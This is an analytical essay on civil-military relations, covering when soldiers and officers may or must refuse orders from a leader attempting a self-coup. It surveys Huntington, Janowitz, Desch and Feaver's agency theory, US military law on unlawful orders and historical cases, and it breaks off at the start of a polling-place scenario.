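# Military refusal and civil-military relations as a democratic safeguard

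## How democracies command their armies, and where an order can be refused

Civil-military relations are the relations between a country's armed forces, its political leaders and its public. In a democracy they rest on civilian control, the rule that elected leaders, not officers, decide whether and how to use the armed forces. Refusal is in tension with that rule. It means withholding cooperation with an order, whether by objecting, delaying, resigning or openly disobeying. It matters for democracy because an elected leader who wants to rule by force needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out.

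A strong army brings two dangers, the more familiar being that its officers take power on their own. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong*, describes the field's central concern as how to get a military strong enough to protect society from its enemies, yet obedient enough not to threaten that society. Some theorists think this fear is overdone. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a formal model in which a growing external threat makes an army more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the external enemy themselves.

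The other danger is that the army obeys a leader who wants to get rid of the institutions that limit him. More obedience would not remedy that. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes how the public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. A leader who sends troops against the legislature is using that delegated force to escape accountability to the public.

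Much therefore depends on what "civilian control" means. In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, Risa Brooks objects to reducing it to following orders. She describes it as a process of oversight in which elected leaders, with their staffs and civil servants, scrutinize what the military does. Eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services and their chairman) similarly wrote in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), that all three branches of the US government share civilian control. If they are right, an order to close a legislature sets one branch with a share of civilian control against another, and an officer cannot decide whether to follow the order simply by resolving to obey civilians.

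### Self-coups, military coups and backsliding

A self-coup is an attempt by a leader who came to office legally to keep or greatly expand their power by illegal means. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in April 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support. In a military coup, soldiers move against the government. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, cite the example of France in 1961, when a group of officers tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from withdrawing from Algeria and failed after he rallied loyal troops and citizens.

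Soldiers help defeat a military coup by obeying the government, and a self-coup by refusing its orders. A captain may not know at the time which is happening, particularly if the president has just announced that the opposition is plotting to overthrow him.

Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government weakens elections, courts, legislatures or civil liberties. It is usually slower than a self-coup, and much of it can happen through statutes, appointments and budgets that are individually lawful. A self-coup normally requires some soldiers to act and the rest to stand aside, so soldiers can stop one in an evening by refusing. Refusal is much less effective against backsliding, because the government may never need to give soldiers an order.

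### The path of one order

Suppose a president expects parliament to impeach him tomorrow morning. The constitution gives him no power to close parliament, but at nine this evening he tells his defence minister to send troops to keep members out of the building. The order has to pass down the chain of command, the line of authority from the head of government to the unit that carries it out.

Ordinarily, several offices would review such an order for its legality and likely effects before it was sent, a process the former secretaries and chairmen call "regular order". A president in this much of a hurry will skip the review, which leaves the defence minister as the first person able to stop him. The minister can ask for the order in writing, so that the president cannot easily deny it later. He can also call the ministry's lawyers, argue, delay telephoning the general, or resign. Resignation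 draws the most attention, but it is a weak obstacle because the president can name a replacement the same night and will presumably choose someone more willing. A minister who refuses the order but stays in office at least forces the president to dismiss him.

The senior commander has more room to question or resist an order than anyone else it passes through, because he turns a politician's instruction into units, routes, hours and rules for the use of weapons. He can ask what the order means and what law it rests on. Brooks and Pion-Berlin list requests for clarification and detailed justification among the ways officers slow an order without challenging its premise. The commander can also speak in public. In 2019 President Sebastián Piñera of Chile declared the country "at war with a powerful enemy" and ordered police and troops to confront demonstrators. General Javier Iturriaga said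 the next day that he was "not at war with anyone", and the civilian defence minister then instructed the troops to stay calm and not to fire on protesters. A commander can also threaten to leave and take others with him. In 1914 a British cavalry brigade commander and seventy-five officers threatened to resign rather than enforce home rule for Ireland, which parliament had passed, and the government backed down.

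Military lawyers in the United States disagree about what a commander should do after concluding that an order is illegal. In *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*, published by CNN in December 2025, Bertrand and Cohen reported on advice that Brigadier General Eric Widmar gave the chairman, General Dan Caine, that November. According to their unnamed sources, Widmar said that commanders in doubt should consult their legal adviser, and that those who judged an order illegal should consider requesting retirement. He did not mention a duty to disobey. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, told CNN that this misunderstood the obligation. He said an officer confident that an order is unlawful should try to persuade the superior to stop or change it, report it through the chain of command, and disobey if persuasion fails. Widmar's advice would do very little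 against an order to close parliament tonight, because a general who asks to retire removes only himself and leaves the order standing for his deputy.

By the time an order to close parliament reaches a battalion, it has probably become something like "secure the perimeter of a government building by 23:00 and admit nobody without a pass". Nothing in that wording is plainly illegal, and the lieutenant colonel who reads it knows less than the general did and has perhaps an hour to decide. He can telephone a military lawyer. A retired Navy lawyer writing in The Daily Signal says that US service members can and do consult one when they doubt an order, though he adds that such doubt is rare. The lawyer's advice will be of little use if neither of them knows the purpose of the operation. Failing that, the lieutenant colonel can comply in a way that makes the order less effective, such as by arriving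 late, or by guarding the front steps and leaving the side entrance unguarded. In Ecuador in October 2019, the army deployed against mass protests as the president had ordered, but it confined itself to securing roads and commercial areas and left most of the repression to the police. Brooks and Pion-Berlin call this conditional compliance.

The soldiers at the door know least about the order, but only they can physically carry it out. A US soldier who fails to obey a lawful order risks a court-martial. One soldier who refuses is easy to replace, but a whole company that stands still while the members walk past is harder to replace. Soldiers can question their sergeant, decline to lay hands on anyone, or go home. They have to choose within minutes, while watching what the soldiers next to them do.

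### Refusal short of defiance

Most resistance along that path stops short of outright refusal. The scholar Eric Hundman, whose work features in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), divides military disobedience into defiance of an order, refinement of it, grudging obedience and exit from the service. Brooks and Pion-Berlin study what military leaders do collectively, and sort their methods by whether they influence politicians through public opinion and political allies, the bureaucracy, the use or withholding of force, or opposition built inside the ranks.

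In Chile in 2019, Tunisia in 2011 and the United States in June 2020, no leader appears to have expressly ordered the military to use force on protesters and met open defiance. The officers had made their reluctance known early enough to avoid an open confrontation. Scholars who count only open defiance will therefore miss cases like these; some have classed the Tunisian army as loyal in 2011 because it never defied an order to fire. But when there was no order and no defiance, an outsider will struggle to tell whether an army deterred its president or the president never meant to use force.

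None of these methods is democratic in itself. In Argentina in 1987, troops sent to retake a base from mutinous soldiers protested against the order to crush the rebellion by slowing their approach. During the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, senior US officers resisted giving President Barack Obama the fully developed counterterrorism option he had asked for, and pressed for the larger counterinsurgency campaign they preferred. The British officers of 1914 were resisting a law that parliament had passed. Troops can slow their march to a parliament building or to a mutineers' barracks, and judging either act requires asking what the order was and who had the right to give it.

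### Three situations that public debate merges

In the scenario above, the order to close parliament is unlawful because the constitution doesn't give the president that power. Small changes to the scenario produce two quite different cases.

Soldiers have clear legal backing to refuse an unlawful order, meaning one that the law forbids the superior to give or the subordinate to carry out. The former secretaries and chairmen state without qualification that law and professional ethics oblige the military to refuse an illegal or unconstitutional order, and that senior civilian and military leaders are responsible for making sure the orders they receive from the president are legal. Oaths and military codes differ on exactly when a soldier must refuse and what happens if he guesses wrong. The procedure for deciding when the duty applies is less firm than the duty itself. Bertrand and Cohen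 report that Widmar also advised Caine that only the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can say whether a president's orders are legal, because an executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling for executive branch employees, including troops. If that reading holds, officers still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but the president's own lawyers decide when it applies.

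Suppose instead that the constitution lets the president suspend parliament for sixty days in an emergency, and he declares one on thin grounds and sends troops to guard the empty building. The order is lawful, even if many officers think that democracy will not survive the sixty days. Under the principles in the 2022 letter, they would have to obey, because elected civilians have "the right to be wrong" and officers must carry out legal orders whose wisdom they doubt, after advising against them. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, describes the conflict this creates for officers who regard themselves as a profession with an ethical code, since the code requires them both to obey lawful orders for the sake of civilian control and to disobey unethical ones. He writes that one influential school of thought about the military profession resolves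 the contradiction in favour of disobedience, citing the Constitution. That argument is about ethics and constitutional meaning, and an officer who relied on it at a court-martial would have a much weaker defence than one who had refused an illegal order.

In the last version, a president whose term ended at noon calls the general at nine that evening, though his successor has taken the oath. The letter addresses this only indirectly, in a passage on elections. The Constitution provides for one commander-in-chief at a time, so the military must assist the incumbent while preparing to serve whomever the voters choose. It seems to follow that a former president's instructions are not orders, and that ignoring them is not disobedience. But this principle does not settle who is commander-in-chief when the end of the term is disputed, either because the leader rejects a court ruling or because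 two people claim the office. A general who decides that question himself involves the army in choosing who governs.

Armies also withdraw support from leaders whose authority has not ended. In Bolivia in 2019, after the Organization of American States found irregularities in the presidential vote count, protests broke out and President Evo Morales asked the military to put them down, but it refused. When he then suggested that he might stand in a new election, the military advised him to step aside, and he did. Refusing to suppress a crowd and advising a sitting president to go have different justifications, so people can approve of the refusal without approving of the advice.

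### Who commands in the United States

In the United States, federal law sets the operational chain of command. It runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that controls forces from several services for a region or a function. The rule applies "Unless otherwise directed by the President". On its face, that clause lets a president change the route, so a president might bypass a secretary who delayed an order.

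The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the best-known officer in the country, is outside the chain of command. Under the U.S. Code's *Chairman* section, he outranks every other officer but may not exercise military command over the Joint Chiefs or any of the armed forces. The *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff* section of the Code allows the president to send messages to the combatant commanders through him, which is probably why popular accounts, including one in The Daily Signal, describe orders as flowing "through the joint chiefs". He has no authority over the messages he passes on. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces the arrangement to the years after the Second World War, when the country wanted its services to work together but feared that a unified military would grow too powerful. Congress settled the present arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols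 Act of 1986, after failed operations in Iran and Lebanon exposed confusion about who was in charge.

The chiefs have a right to speak. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* section, the chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary. If another chief submits a dissent from the chairman's advice, the chairman must present it alongside his own view. Any member may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary. These are real powers to object, and the chairman's access to the president can make them matter a lot. CNN has reported that Caine presents military options to the president more often than the secretary, Pete Hegseth, does. But if a chairman refuses to pass on an order, the president can send it through another channel.

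The combatant commander is the first uniformed officer whose refusal would stop an order, at least until the president replaced him. The president appoints this four-star officer, and the Senate confirms him. He directs the forces assigned to him and can suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial. He could use these powers either to enforce a doubtful order or to block it. By default, an order to send active-duty troops to the Capitol would go from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the head of Northern Command, whose area includes the continental United States, and then to the Army forces under that command.

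Two other lines of authority run alongside this one. Forces not assigned to a combatant command answer to the president through the secretary of defense and the civilian secretary of their own service. The National Guard, the state-based reserve, normally answers to a governor until the president calls it into federal service. On 11 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Army and the Navy both had acting secretaries, and the Army's vice chief was doing the job of its chief of staff. The ProPublica reporter Raquel Rutledge wrote in 2026 that the chairman's lawyer, Widmar, was also leaving, retiring nearly a year before the end of his term for what he called personal reasons.

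## Theories of civilian control

Statutes specify who may give a general orders, but they do not explain why the general obeys a politician when only the general has tanks. Political scientists have proposed several explanations since the 1950s, mainly to understand why some armies seize power and others do not. Readers therefore usually have to infer from each theory's premises what an army will do when the president seizes power.

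### Autonomy in return for obedience

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) sets out the most influential theory of civilian control. Huntington thought officers obey because they belong to a profession, with its own expertise, sense of responsibility and corporate identity. Civilians secure that obedience through a bargain he called "objective control". They decide when to use force and for what purpose, and leave officers to run operations. In exchange, officers stay out of politics. Owens explains in *Civilian Rumsfeld* (2003) that Huntington offered the bargain as a way to keep an army both strong and obedient.

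Huntington wanted to avoid "subjective control", in which civilians involve themselves in military affairs at every level and try to make the army resemble civilian society. Desch (1999) adds in *Civilian Control of the Military* that civilian factions may turn to subjective control during internal conflicts because it can win them the army's support.

Huntington wrote that a highly professional officer corps stands ready to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". On the plainest reading, a professional general would therefore obey an elected president who ordered troops to close parliament. The general might refuse on the ground that the president had forfeited his legitimacy, but that is a political judgement, and an officer who has followed Huntington's prescription has spent a career keeping such judgements out of his thinking.

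Huntington defended disobedience in some cases, including when a statesman gives a militarily absurd order on a matter with no political implications. A hypothetical example is an absurd order about where to place the artillery. This exception does not cover an order to close parliament, which is entirely political.

The theory is more useful at an earlier stage. The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* credits Huntington with the point that it matters which civilians control the army, as well as whether civilians do. An officer corps that promotes on merit and belongs to no party is hard for one party to capture. On this theory, a leader who plans to rule by force should want to break the bargain through promotions and dismissals before giving his orders.

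### Professional armies that intervened

Several professional armies have staged coups, contrary to the theory that professional autonomy keeps officers out of politics. Brazil's officers took power in 1964, and Chile's army overthrew an elected president in 1973 after largely staying out of government since the early 1930s. In her 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, Brooks cites work by Samuel Finer, Bengt Abrahamsson and Alfred Stepan on armies in Latin America, Asia and elsewhere. They observed that professionalization can give officers a reason to enter politics, to defend their autonomy and their mission. Stepan described a "new professionalism" of internal warfare in Brazil. Officers who study how to defeat subversion at home will count schools, unions and economic policy as part of their expertise.

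Huntington's defenders can reply that these armies were not truly professional. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* summarizes his position as "a military that does not obey is not professional". That reply makes the theory circular. If obedience is part of the definition of a professional army, then by definition a professional army cannot stage a coup, and professionalism cannot explain why an army obeyed.

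*Agency Theory*, an article on whether newer theories suit African states, suggests a more charitable reading, in which officers may obey in return for autonomy rather than because obedience is part of what "professional" means. That would make the claim testable, and a defender can say that in Brazil and Chile the civilians broke the bargain first. Desch classes both as cases in which state and society threatened the military. But a defender who says this concedes a great deal, because autonomy then keeps officers out of politics only for as long as they believe their autonomy is safe.

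Armies also do not seem to need this autonomy to stay obedient. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak 2020) describes how the Canadian forces have argued for objective control since 1963 while politicians largely ignored them. Canada has still had no coup. In Peter Feaver's reading of the Cold War, American civilians habitually intruded into military affairs and the officer corps stayed subordinate anyway. Huntington had also warned that the United States could not prevail in that conflict unless its society moved towards the conservative values of its officers, but American society became more liberal and the country prevailed. Objective control may still be a good way to run an army, but these cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that officers obey because of it.

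### Apolitical officers and a partisan president

American officers nonetheless learn a version of Huntington's bargain early in their careers. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes it as a belief that the military will leave politicians alone if they grant it autonomy, and quotes the historian Samuel Watson's summary, "No coup, no problem". That standard would not count a self-coup as a problem if the army obeyed the leader carrying it out.

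Brooks argues that these norms leave officers badly prepared for politicization, the drawing of the armed forces into partisan conflict. An officer who believes that professionals are by definition apolitical has little reason to examine whether his own actions have political effects. She gives resignation in protest as an example. Such a resignation can mobilize the public against a president's policy, which makes it a political act whatever the officer's motive. In a survey in the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels said an officer could appropriately resign over an order he thought unwise. By 2013 the figure in a comparable survey was 63 per cent. These figures measure what veterans approved of in a hypothetical case, not how many serving generals would resign.

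The same blind spot affects how officers treat a president who claims the army as his own. In 2017 Donald Trump spoke to troops at an air force base about their votes for him, and later that year he urged military personnel to lobby Congress for his programme. Brooks describes three poor ways for commanders to respond. They can say nothing, because contradicting a president feels partisan, or do what he asks, because deferring to civilians feels neutral. They can also quietly delay and slant their advice, which the public cannot see. Silence and compliance may both lead the public to think the army has sided with the president.

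Huntington's norms also weaken the oversight that Brooks regards as the substance of civilian control, because they encourage officers to treat civilian scrutiny of operations as trespass. In surveys from 1998 and 2009, majorities of officers thought that military leaders should insist, rather than merely advise, on which units to use when sending forces abroad. An army can therefore obey a president's orders promptly while resenting the legislators who inquire into how it carried them out. (Her remaining paradox, that keeping politics out of military advice produces worse strategy, is about wars rather than self-coups.)

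### Shared values and shared agreements

Morris Janowitz doubted that an army could stay far apart from politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that the line between war and peace was fading and that armies were becoming "constabulary forces", always ready to act and committed to using as little force as possible. Soldiers doing this work need political awareness. Janowitz wanted them to absorb the values of the society they served, as citizen-soldiers do, and expected officers' education and a code of military honour to keep them restrained. The law professor Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, notes his warning that a culturally isolated military might develop interests at odds with society's needs.

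Janowitz's theory gives more hope than Huntington's when the president is the danger, because soldiers who share the public's attachment to elections should dislike an order to cancel one. But a president who attempts a self-coup usually has millions of supporters, and an army that mirrors a divided public will contain many of them. Feaver objects that Janowitz, like Huntington, relies on officers' willingness to submit and says little about how civilians control them from day to day.

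Rebecca Schiff's concordance theory, set out in 1995, also rejects the idea that armies must be kept separate from civilian society. She treats the military, the political leaders and the citizenry as partners. In her account, the military is less likely to intervene at home if the three agree on four things: who becomes an officer, how the country makes decisions about defence, how it recruits soldiers, and what style the military adopts. They can agree with or without a sharp separation between soldiers and civilians, so the theory can cover countries that Huntington's model fits badly. A self-coup sets the political leadership against much of the citizenry. The theory implies that military intervention then becomes more likely, but it does not predict which side the military would take.

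### Where the threat comes from

Desch thinks all these accounts start too late in the causal chain. Professional culture and shared values may well affect obedience, but he thinks whether a country has them depends on the kind of threat it faces. He expects civilian control to be firmest when external threats are high and internal ones low, because a foreign enemy unites civilians and turns officers' attention outward. He expects it to be weakest when internal threats are high and external ones low. When both are high, or both are low, the outcome depends more on other factors, especially whether military doctrine directs the army against foreign or domestic enemies. McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which external danger makes a coup less attractive, supports the claim that external threats strengthen civilian control.

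Desch expects armies that train for internal missions to be harder to control than armies that train for foreign wars. On this view, Janowitz's constabulary soldier looks riskier.

Desch pays more attention than most theorists to who is endangered by an internal threat. If society threatens both the government and the army, he expects the army to support a civilian dictatorship, citing Alberto Fujimori's Peru. If the government threatens both the army and society, he expects a coup that installs different civilians, as in France in May 1958. Officers care most about the survival of the force, then its cohesion, then their autonomy, and then their budget. This suggests that a president has a good chance of closing parliament if he leaves the army's own interests alone, and a better one if he can persuade officers that parliament or a protest movement threatens them as well, even if it does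 not. Desch accepts that in uncertain conditions what matters is the threat officers perceive, and a president can do a good deal to shape their perceptions.

Desch's theory has a weakness when applied to military refusal, because it measures civilian control by who prevails when civilian and military preferences differ. By this measure, an army that reluctantly closes parliament because the president insists is under firm civilian control. Desch also writes that an assertive legislature, though constitutional, is likely to weaken civilian control by diluting executive authority. The former US defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who say that all three branches share civilian control would presumably disagree.

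### Working, shirking and punishment

Feaver's agency theory, set out in *Armed Servants* (2003), explains officers' obedience by their incentives rather than their identity. It comes from economics, where a "principal", such as an employer, delegates work to an "agent", such as an employee, who has his own interests and knows more about the job. In Feaver's version, civilians are the principals and officers are the agents. According to the book's summary, obedience depends on "strategic calculations of whether civilians will catch and punish misbehavior".

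Officers are "working" when they diligently do what civilians want, and "shirking" when they do not. Shirking includes campaigning energetically for one's own policy and leaking to the press, as well as stalling. Officers can also shirk by giving misleading advice. A general can exaggerate the cost of an operation he wants to avoid, much as a mechanic can recommend an expensive repair because the car's owner cannot judge the engine. Besides competent execution, civilians want to make the important decisions themselves, choose which decisions to leave to officers, and prevent conduct that would undermine civilian supremacy in the long run.

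Feaver assumes that officers also want autonomy, honour (which for most of them includes the honour of obeying), and policies that do not waste their lives and that give them overwhelming force in battle. This lets him incorporate Huntington's professional ethic and Janowitz's shared values, since either brings what the agent wants closer to what the principal wants.

Civilians can monitor officers in several ways, some much more intrusive than others. They can screen candidates for promotion, or rely on "fire alarms", meaning journalists, think tanks and rival services with their own reasons to expose misconduct. They can also use "police patrols", such as audits and legislative hearings, or write the rules of engagement themselves. At the extreme, they can take a task away from the military. Because officers dislike intrusion, civilians can reward good behaviour with lighter monitoring,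 and Feaver reinterprets Huntington's grant of autonomy as a reward of this kind.

Punishments include budget cuts, closer monitoring, forced retirement, possibly at a lower rank, and court-martial. Feaver also includes extralegal measures, which range from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges. Unlike the usual economic models, his does not assume that a principal who detects shirking will punish it, since a politician may hesitate to punish a popular general who commands troops.

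Feaver uses this to explain why American officers shirked more in the 1990s than during the Cold War, an argument Owens summarizes. Officers and civilians disagreed widely during the Cold War, but officers mostly worked, partly because President Harry Truman had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a national hero, even though Truman himself was unpopular. Officers concluded from the dismissal that shirking was dangerous. In the 1990s preferences diverged further, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Colin Powell, was popular and politically skilled, and President Bill Clinton seemed unlikely to punish anyone. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber 2012) compares MacArthur's case with Powell's obstruction of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, to work out when civilians punish officers.

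The explanation is plausible, but it depends on measuring things that observers describe differently. Owens reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later writes that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. In 1999, Desch criticized earlier principal-agent work as more a framework than a theory, and argued that it should logically predict constant tension. Feaver's attention to changing expectations of punishment answers the second criticism better than the first.

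### A worked example

A simplified condition, cruder than Feaver's own model, captures the officer's calculation. He complies when

d × g × c ≥ b

Here d is the chance that civilians detect his failure to comply, g is the chance that they punish him if they detect it, c is what he loses if punished, and b is what he gains by not complying.

Suppose an officer wants to stall a policy he dislikes, and stalling is worth 4 to him (b = 4). Detection is very likely (d = 0.9), and punishment would mean a loss of 10 (c = 10). If he thinks there is an even chance of being punished if he is caught (g = 0.5), his expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, which exceeds 4, so he complies. If he thinks the president is weak and puts the chance at 0.3, the expected loss falls to 2.7 and he stalls. He switches from stalling to complying when his estimate rises a little above 0.44. Only his estimate of the president's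 willingness to punish differs between the two cases; his opinion of the policy and the quality of the monitoring stay the same.

Professional honour affects b. If disobeying troubles this officer enough to cut his gain from 4 to 2, he complies even under the weak president, because 2.7 exceeds 2. Better surveillance raises d. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect officers who see themselves losing autonomy this way to bargain more with the president over how many resources he commits to a crisis.

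Now suppose the president orders the officer to close parliament. The officer finds the order abhorrent, so refusing is worth 8 to him. At even odds of punishment the expected cost is still 4.5, so he refuses. The president then threatens prison instead of early retirement, which doubles c to 20. The expected cost rises to 9, and the officer obeys. In the model, this is a success for the principal. Refusing an abusive order is classed as shirking, just as stalling over a budget cut is, because b measures only how much the officer wants to refuse, not whether he has good reason to.

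The condition also leaves out punishment for obeying. If a court or a restored parliament might later prosecute the officer, he has to add the expected penalty to the right-hand side. In the original example, an expected penalty of 1 would change his mind, since 4.5 is less than 5. The value of g also depends on whether the president will still hold office next week, which depends on what the other commanders do.

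Feaver limited the theory to countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. *Agency Theory* argues that this is too restrictive, because regional bodies can impose penalties that a weak government cannot. It cites the 1998 intervention by southern African states in Lesotho against a suspected coup. The same reasoning could apply to officers who help a president overthrow the constitution, if neighbouring states are willing to treat that as a coup.

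### When the principal is the danger

Feaver is explicit about which error he prefers. He wants officers to advise against foolish adventures, strenuously if need be, and then to carry out their orders, because "foolish working" serves a republic better than "enlightened shirking". His critics think that this guards against only half the danger. Parsons, who resigned from the US military academy at West Point in 2025, writes in Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* (2025) that the field has largely ignored civilian leaders who threaten civil society. To the familiar requirements that an army be able to defend the community and not attack it on its own initiative, he adds that the authorities must not use it against the community. More obedience makes that last requirement harder to meet. (His further claim, that officers must sometimes resist lawful orders, is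 a separate and more disputed step.)

Harig (2026), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Prevention of Democratic Backsliding*, agrees that most scholarship treats the military as the threat. Rosa Brooks goes further in an essay that describes unprecedented authoritarian threats to the United States. After listing the senior officers Trump dismissed in 2025, she remarks that civilians are "most assuredly controlling the military". Her larger point is that a government can now coerce people through payroll, grant and data systems without deploying soldiers, which no theory of military obedience covers in much depth.

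The complaint is fair, though slightly overstated. Desch's scheme included army-backed civilian dictatorship, and agency theory contains the beginnings of an answer. In Feaver's terms, a president who closes parliament is also shirking, because he is the public's agent, and he is doing so on a much larger scale than a general who delays carrying out an order. But Feaver's model is mainly about how a president catches a shirking general, and it does not cover what the general owes the public when the president shirks.

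Defenders of obedience can accept all of this and still argue that obedience is the better general rule, since most disputes between generals and politicians are about budgets, wars and personnel rather than the survival of parliament. Kohn (1997) calls control by elected civilians fundamental to democracy because it bases a nation's purposes on the popular will, whereas military leaders, by the nature of their work, focus on internal order and external security. An officer corps with that outlook is an unlikely guardian of civil liberties. Desch adds that voters can replace civilians who make bad decisions but have much more trouble holding generals to account. He also thinks that even justified disobedience can do harm. In his view, Charles de Gaulle was right to break with the Vichy government in 1940, but the break set an unfortunate precedent for later French civil-military relations.

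The strongest of these arguments is that officers should tolerate a leader's mistakes because voters can correct them at the next election. An order to cancel that election, or to shut out elected legislators, removes this means of correction and therefore the reason to obey. This exception is narrow. Many of the cases that worry Parsons, such as using troops against protesters or treating criminal suspects as enemy combatants, leave the next election in place, at least on paper, and officers will disagree about whether they are steps towards abolishing it. After examining how military leaders in the Americas reacted to democratic backsliding, Harig concludes that scholars should be cautious about prescribing disobedience.

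## When the law requires soldiers to refuse, and what soldiers say they would do

A soldier who refuses an order may have to defend the refusal at a court-martial. US military law defines the penalties for disobedience much more precisely than it defines when a soldier should disobey.

### Two oaths

People joining the US armed forces swear one of two oaths. In the U.S. Army's *Oath of Enlistment*, recruits promise to support and defend the Constitution and to "obey the orders of the President of ..." and of the officers above them. They promise to obey "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", the federal statute that contains military criminal law. The U.S. Army's *Oath of Commissioned Officers* includes the same promise to defend the Constitution but mentions neither the president nor orders. Officers swear instead to discharge the duties of their office "well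 and faithfully".

Retired lieutenant general Mark Hertling thinks this difference shows who is responsible for stopping an illegal order. He argues in The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* that officers make no promise to obey because they are supposed to act as "constitutional circuit breakers", checking orders so that only lawful ones reach enlisted troops.

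This is sensible as professional ethics, since officers usually know more than privates about what an order is for, but it is weaker as a reading of the oath. Federal law prescribes the same words for civil servants and almost everyone else who takes federal office, so the lack of a promise to obey probably has little to do with military orders. Officers also commit the same crime as enlisted soldiers if they wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior officer. Under GovInfo's *Title 32—National Guard*, officers of the National Guard do swear to obey both the president and their state's governor.

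### The offences, and the missing definition

The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, collects the law on refusing orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer can receive any punishment short of death, or a death sentence in wartime. Separate articles cover disobeying a sergeant and failing to obey a regulation. Soldiers who refuse together, intending to override lawful military authority, commit mutiny, which can carry a death sentence even in peacetime. Members of a company who refuse together therefore risk a much more serious charge than a soldier who refuses alone.

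The disobedience offences apply only to lawful orders, but the code does not define "lawful". Dan Maurer, the retired Army lawyer who criticized the advice given to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, describes this gap in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026). The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, gives partial tests. The person giving the order must have the authority to do so, the order must relate to military duty, and it must not conflict with the recipient's legal rights. Maurer applies these tests to a drone operator told to fire on a boat suspected of carrying drugs. The order passes all three tests because it comes through the chain of command, serves a military mission and does not conflict with the operator's own rights, yet most expert commentators think such strikes are illegal.

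Under the Manual, a court may also infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys such an order at his "peril". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia that he considered unlawful, and a court-martial convicted him. *Reforming Military Obedience*, by the legal adviser Ellen Nohle, cites his case among the precedents for the presumption of lawfulness.

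According to Maurer, obeying an unlawful order is not in itself an offence under the military code. The duty to refuse is a strong professional norm, but prosecutors can enforce it only indirectly, by charging the soldier with whatever crime he committed in carrying out the order.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

A soldier charged with such a crime can argue that he was following orders. The defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An order that such a person would recognise as unlawful is called manifestly unlawful. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. It also says that subordinates need not screen orders for "questionable points of legality" and may presume them lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

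The standard of obvious illegality suits massacres better than self-coups. Maurer cites the legal scholar Mark Osiel, who thinks an order's illegality becomes obvious through its moral gravity, its irregular procedure and the clarity of the law it breaks. Moral gravity makes an order to shoot prisoners obviously illegal. But an order to check passes outside a legislature seems to have very little moral gravity, so a soldier would have to notice irregular procedure, such as the order coming at midnight from someone who does not normally command him. Nohle makes a related argument about war powers, that soldiers assessing an order may in practice rely on rules that protect human dignity, but not on rules about who may decide to use force. By that logic, a soldier has a much stronger basis for refusing to torture a legislator than for refusing to lock him out of the legislature.

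German law limits the duty to obey more directly. Under the Soldiers Act, a soldier may ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and he must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. If he obeys anyway, he is guilty only if he recognized the crime or if it was obvious from the circumstances he knew, which is close to the American test. The two systems differ more in how they treat a mistaken refusal. An American soldier bears the risk of his mistake, but a German soldier who wrongly believes that an order falls into one of these categories has a narrow excuse. He can escape responsibility if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order through legal channels first.

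### Who decides afterwards

At a court-martial, the military judge ordinarily decides whether an order was lawful, not the panel members who act as the jury. If the judge finds the order lawful, a soldier who refused it on principle has lost most of his defense.

He must then seek relief from the military courts. Sampson (2026), in *Court overturns 2023 ruling that wiped Bowe Bergdahl’s conviction*, reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that only the military justice system could reverse the conviction of Bergdahl, a soldier who had left his post in Afghanistan. Bergdahl was not convicted of refusing an unlawful order, but a soldier convicted of disobedience would presumably face the same limit.

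If Widmar is right that the Justice Department's legal opinions bind the executive branch, it is unclear how much weight a military judge, who is also an officer in that branch, would have to give them.

### A captain at a polling place

Suppose it is four in the afternoon on election day, and the polls close at eight. A captain commands a hundred active-duty soldiers on the edge of a city. His battalion commander radios that an armed group is heading for a school where people are voting, and orders him to clear the building and admit nobody until further notice.

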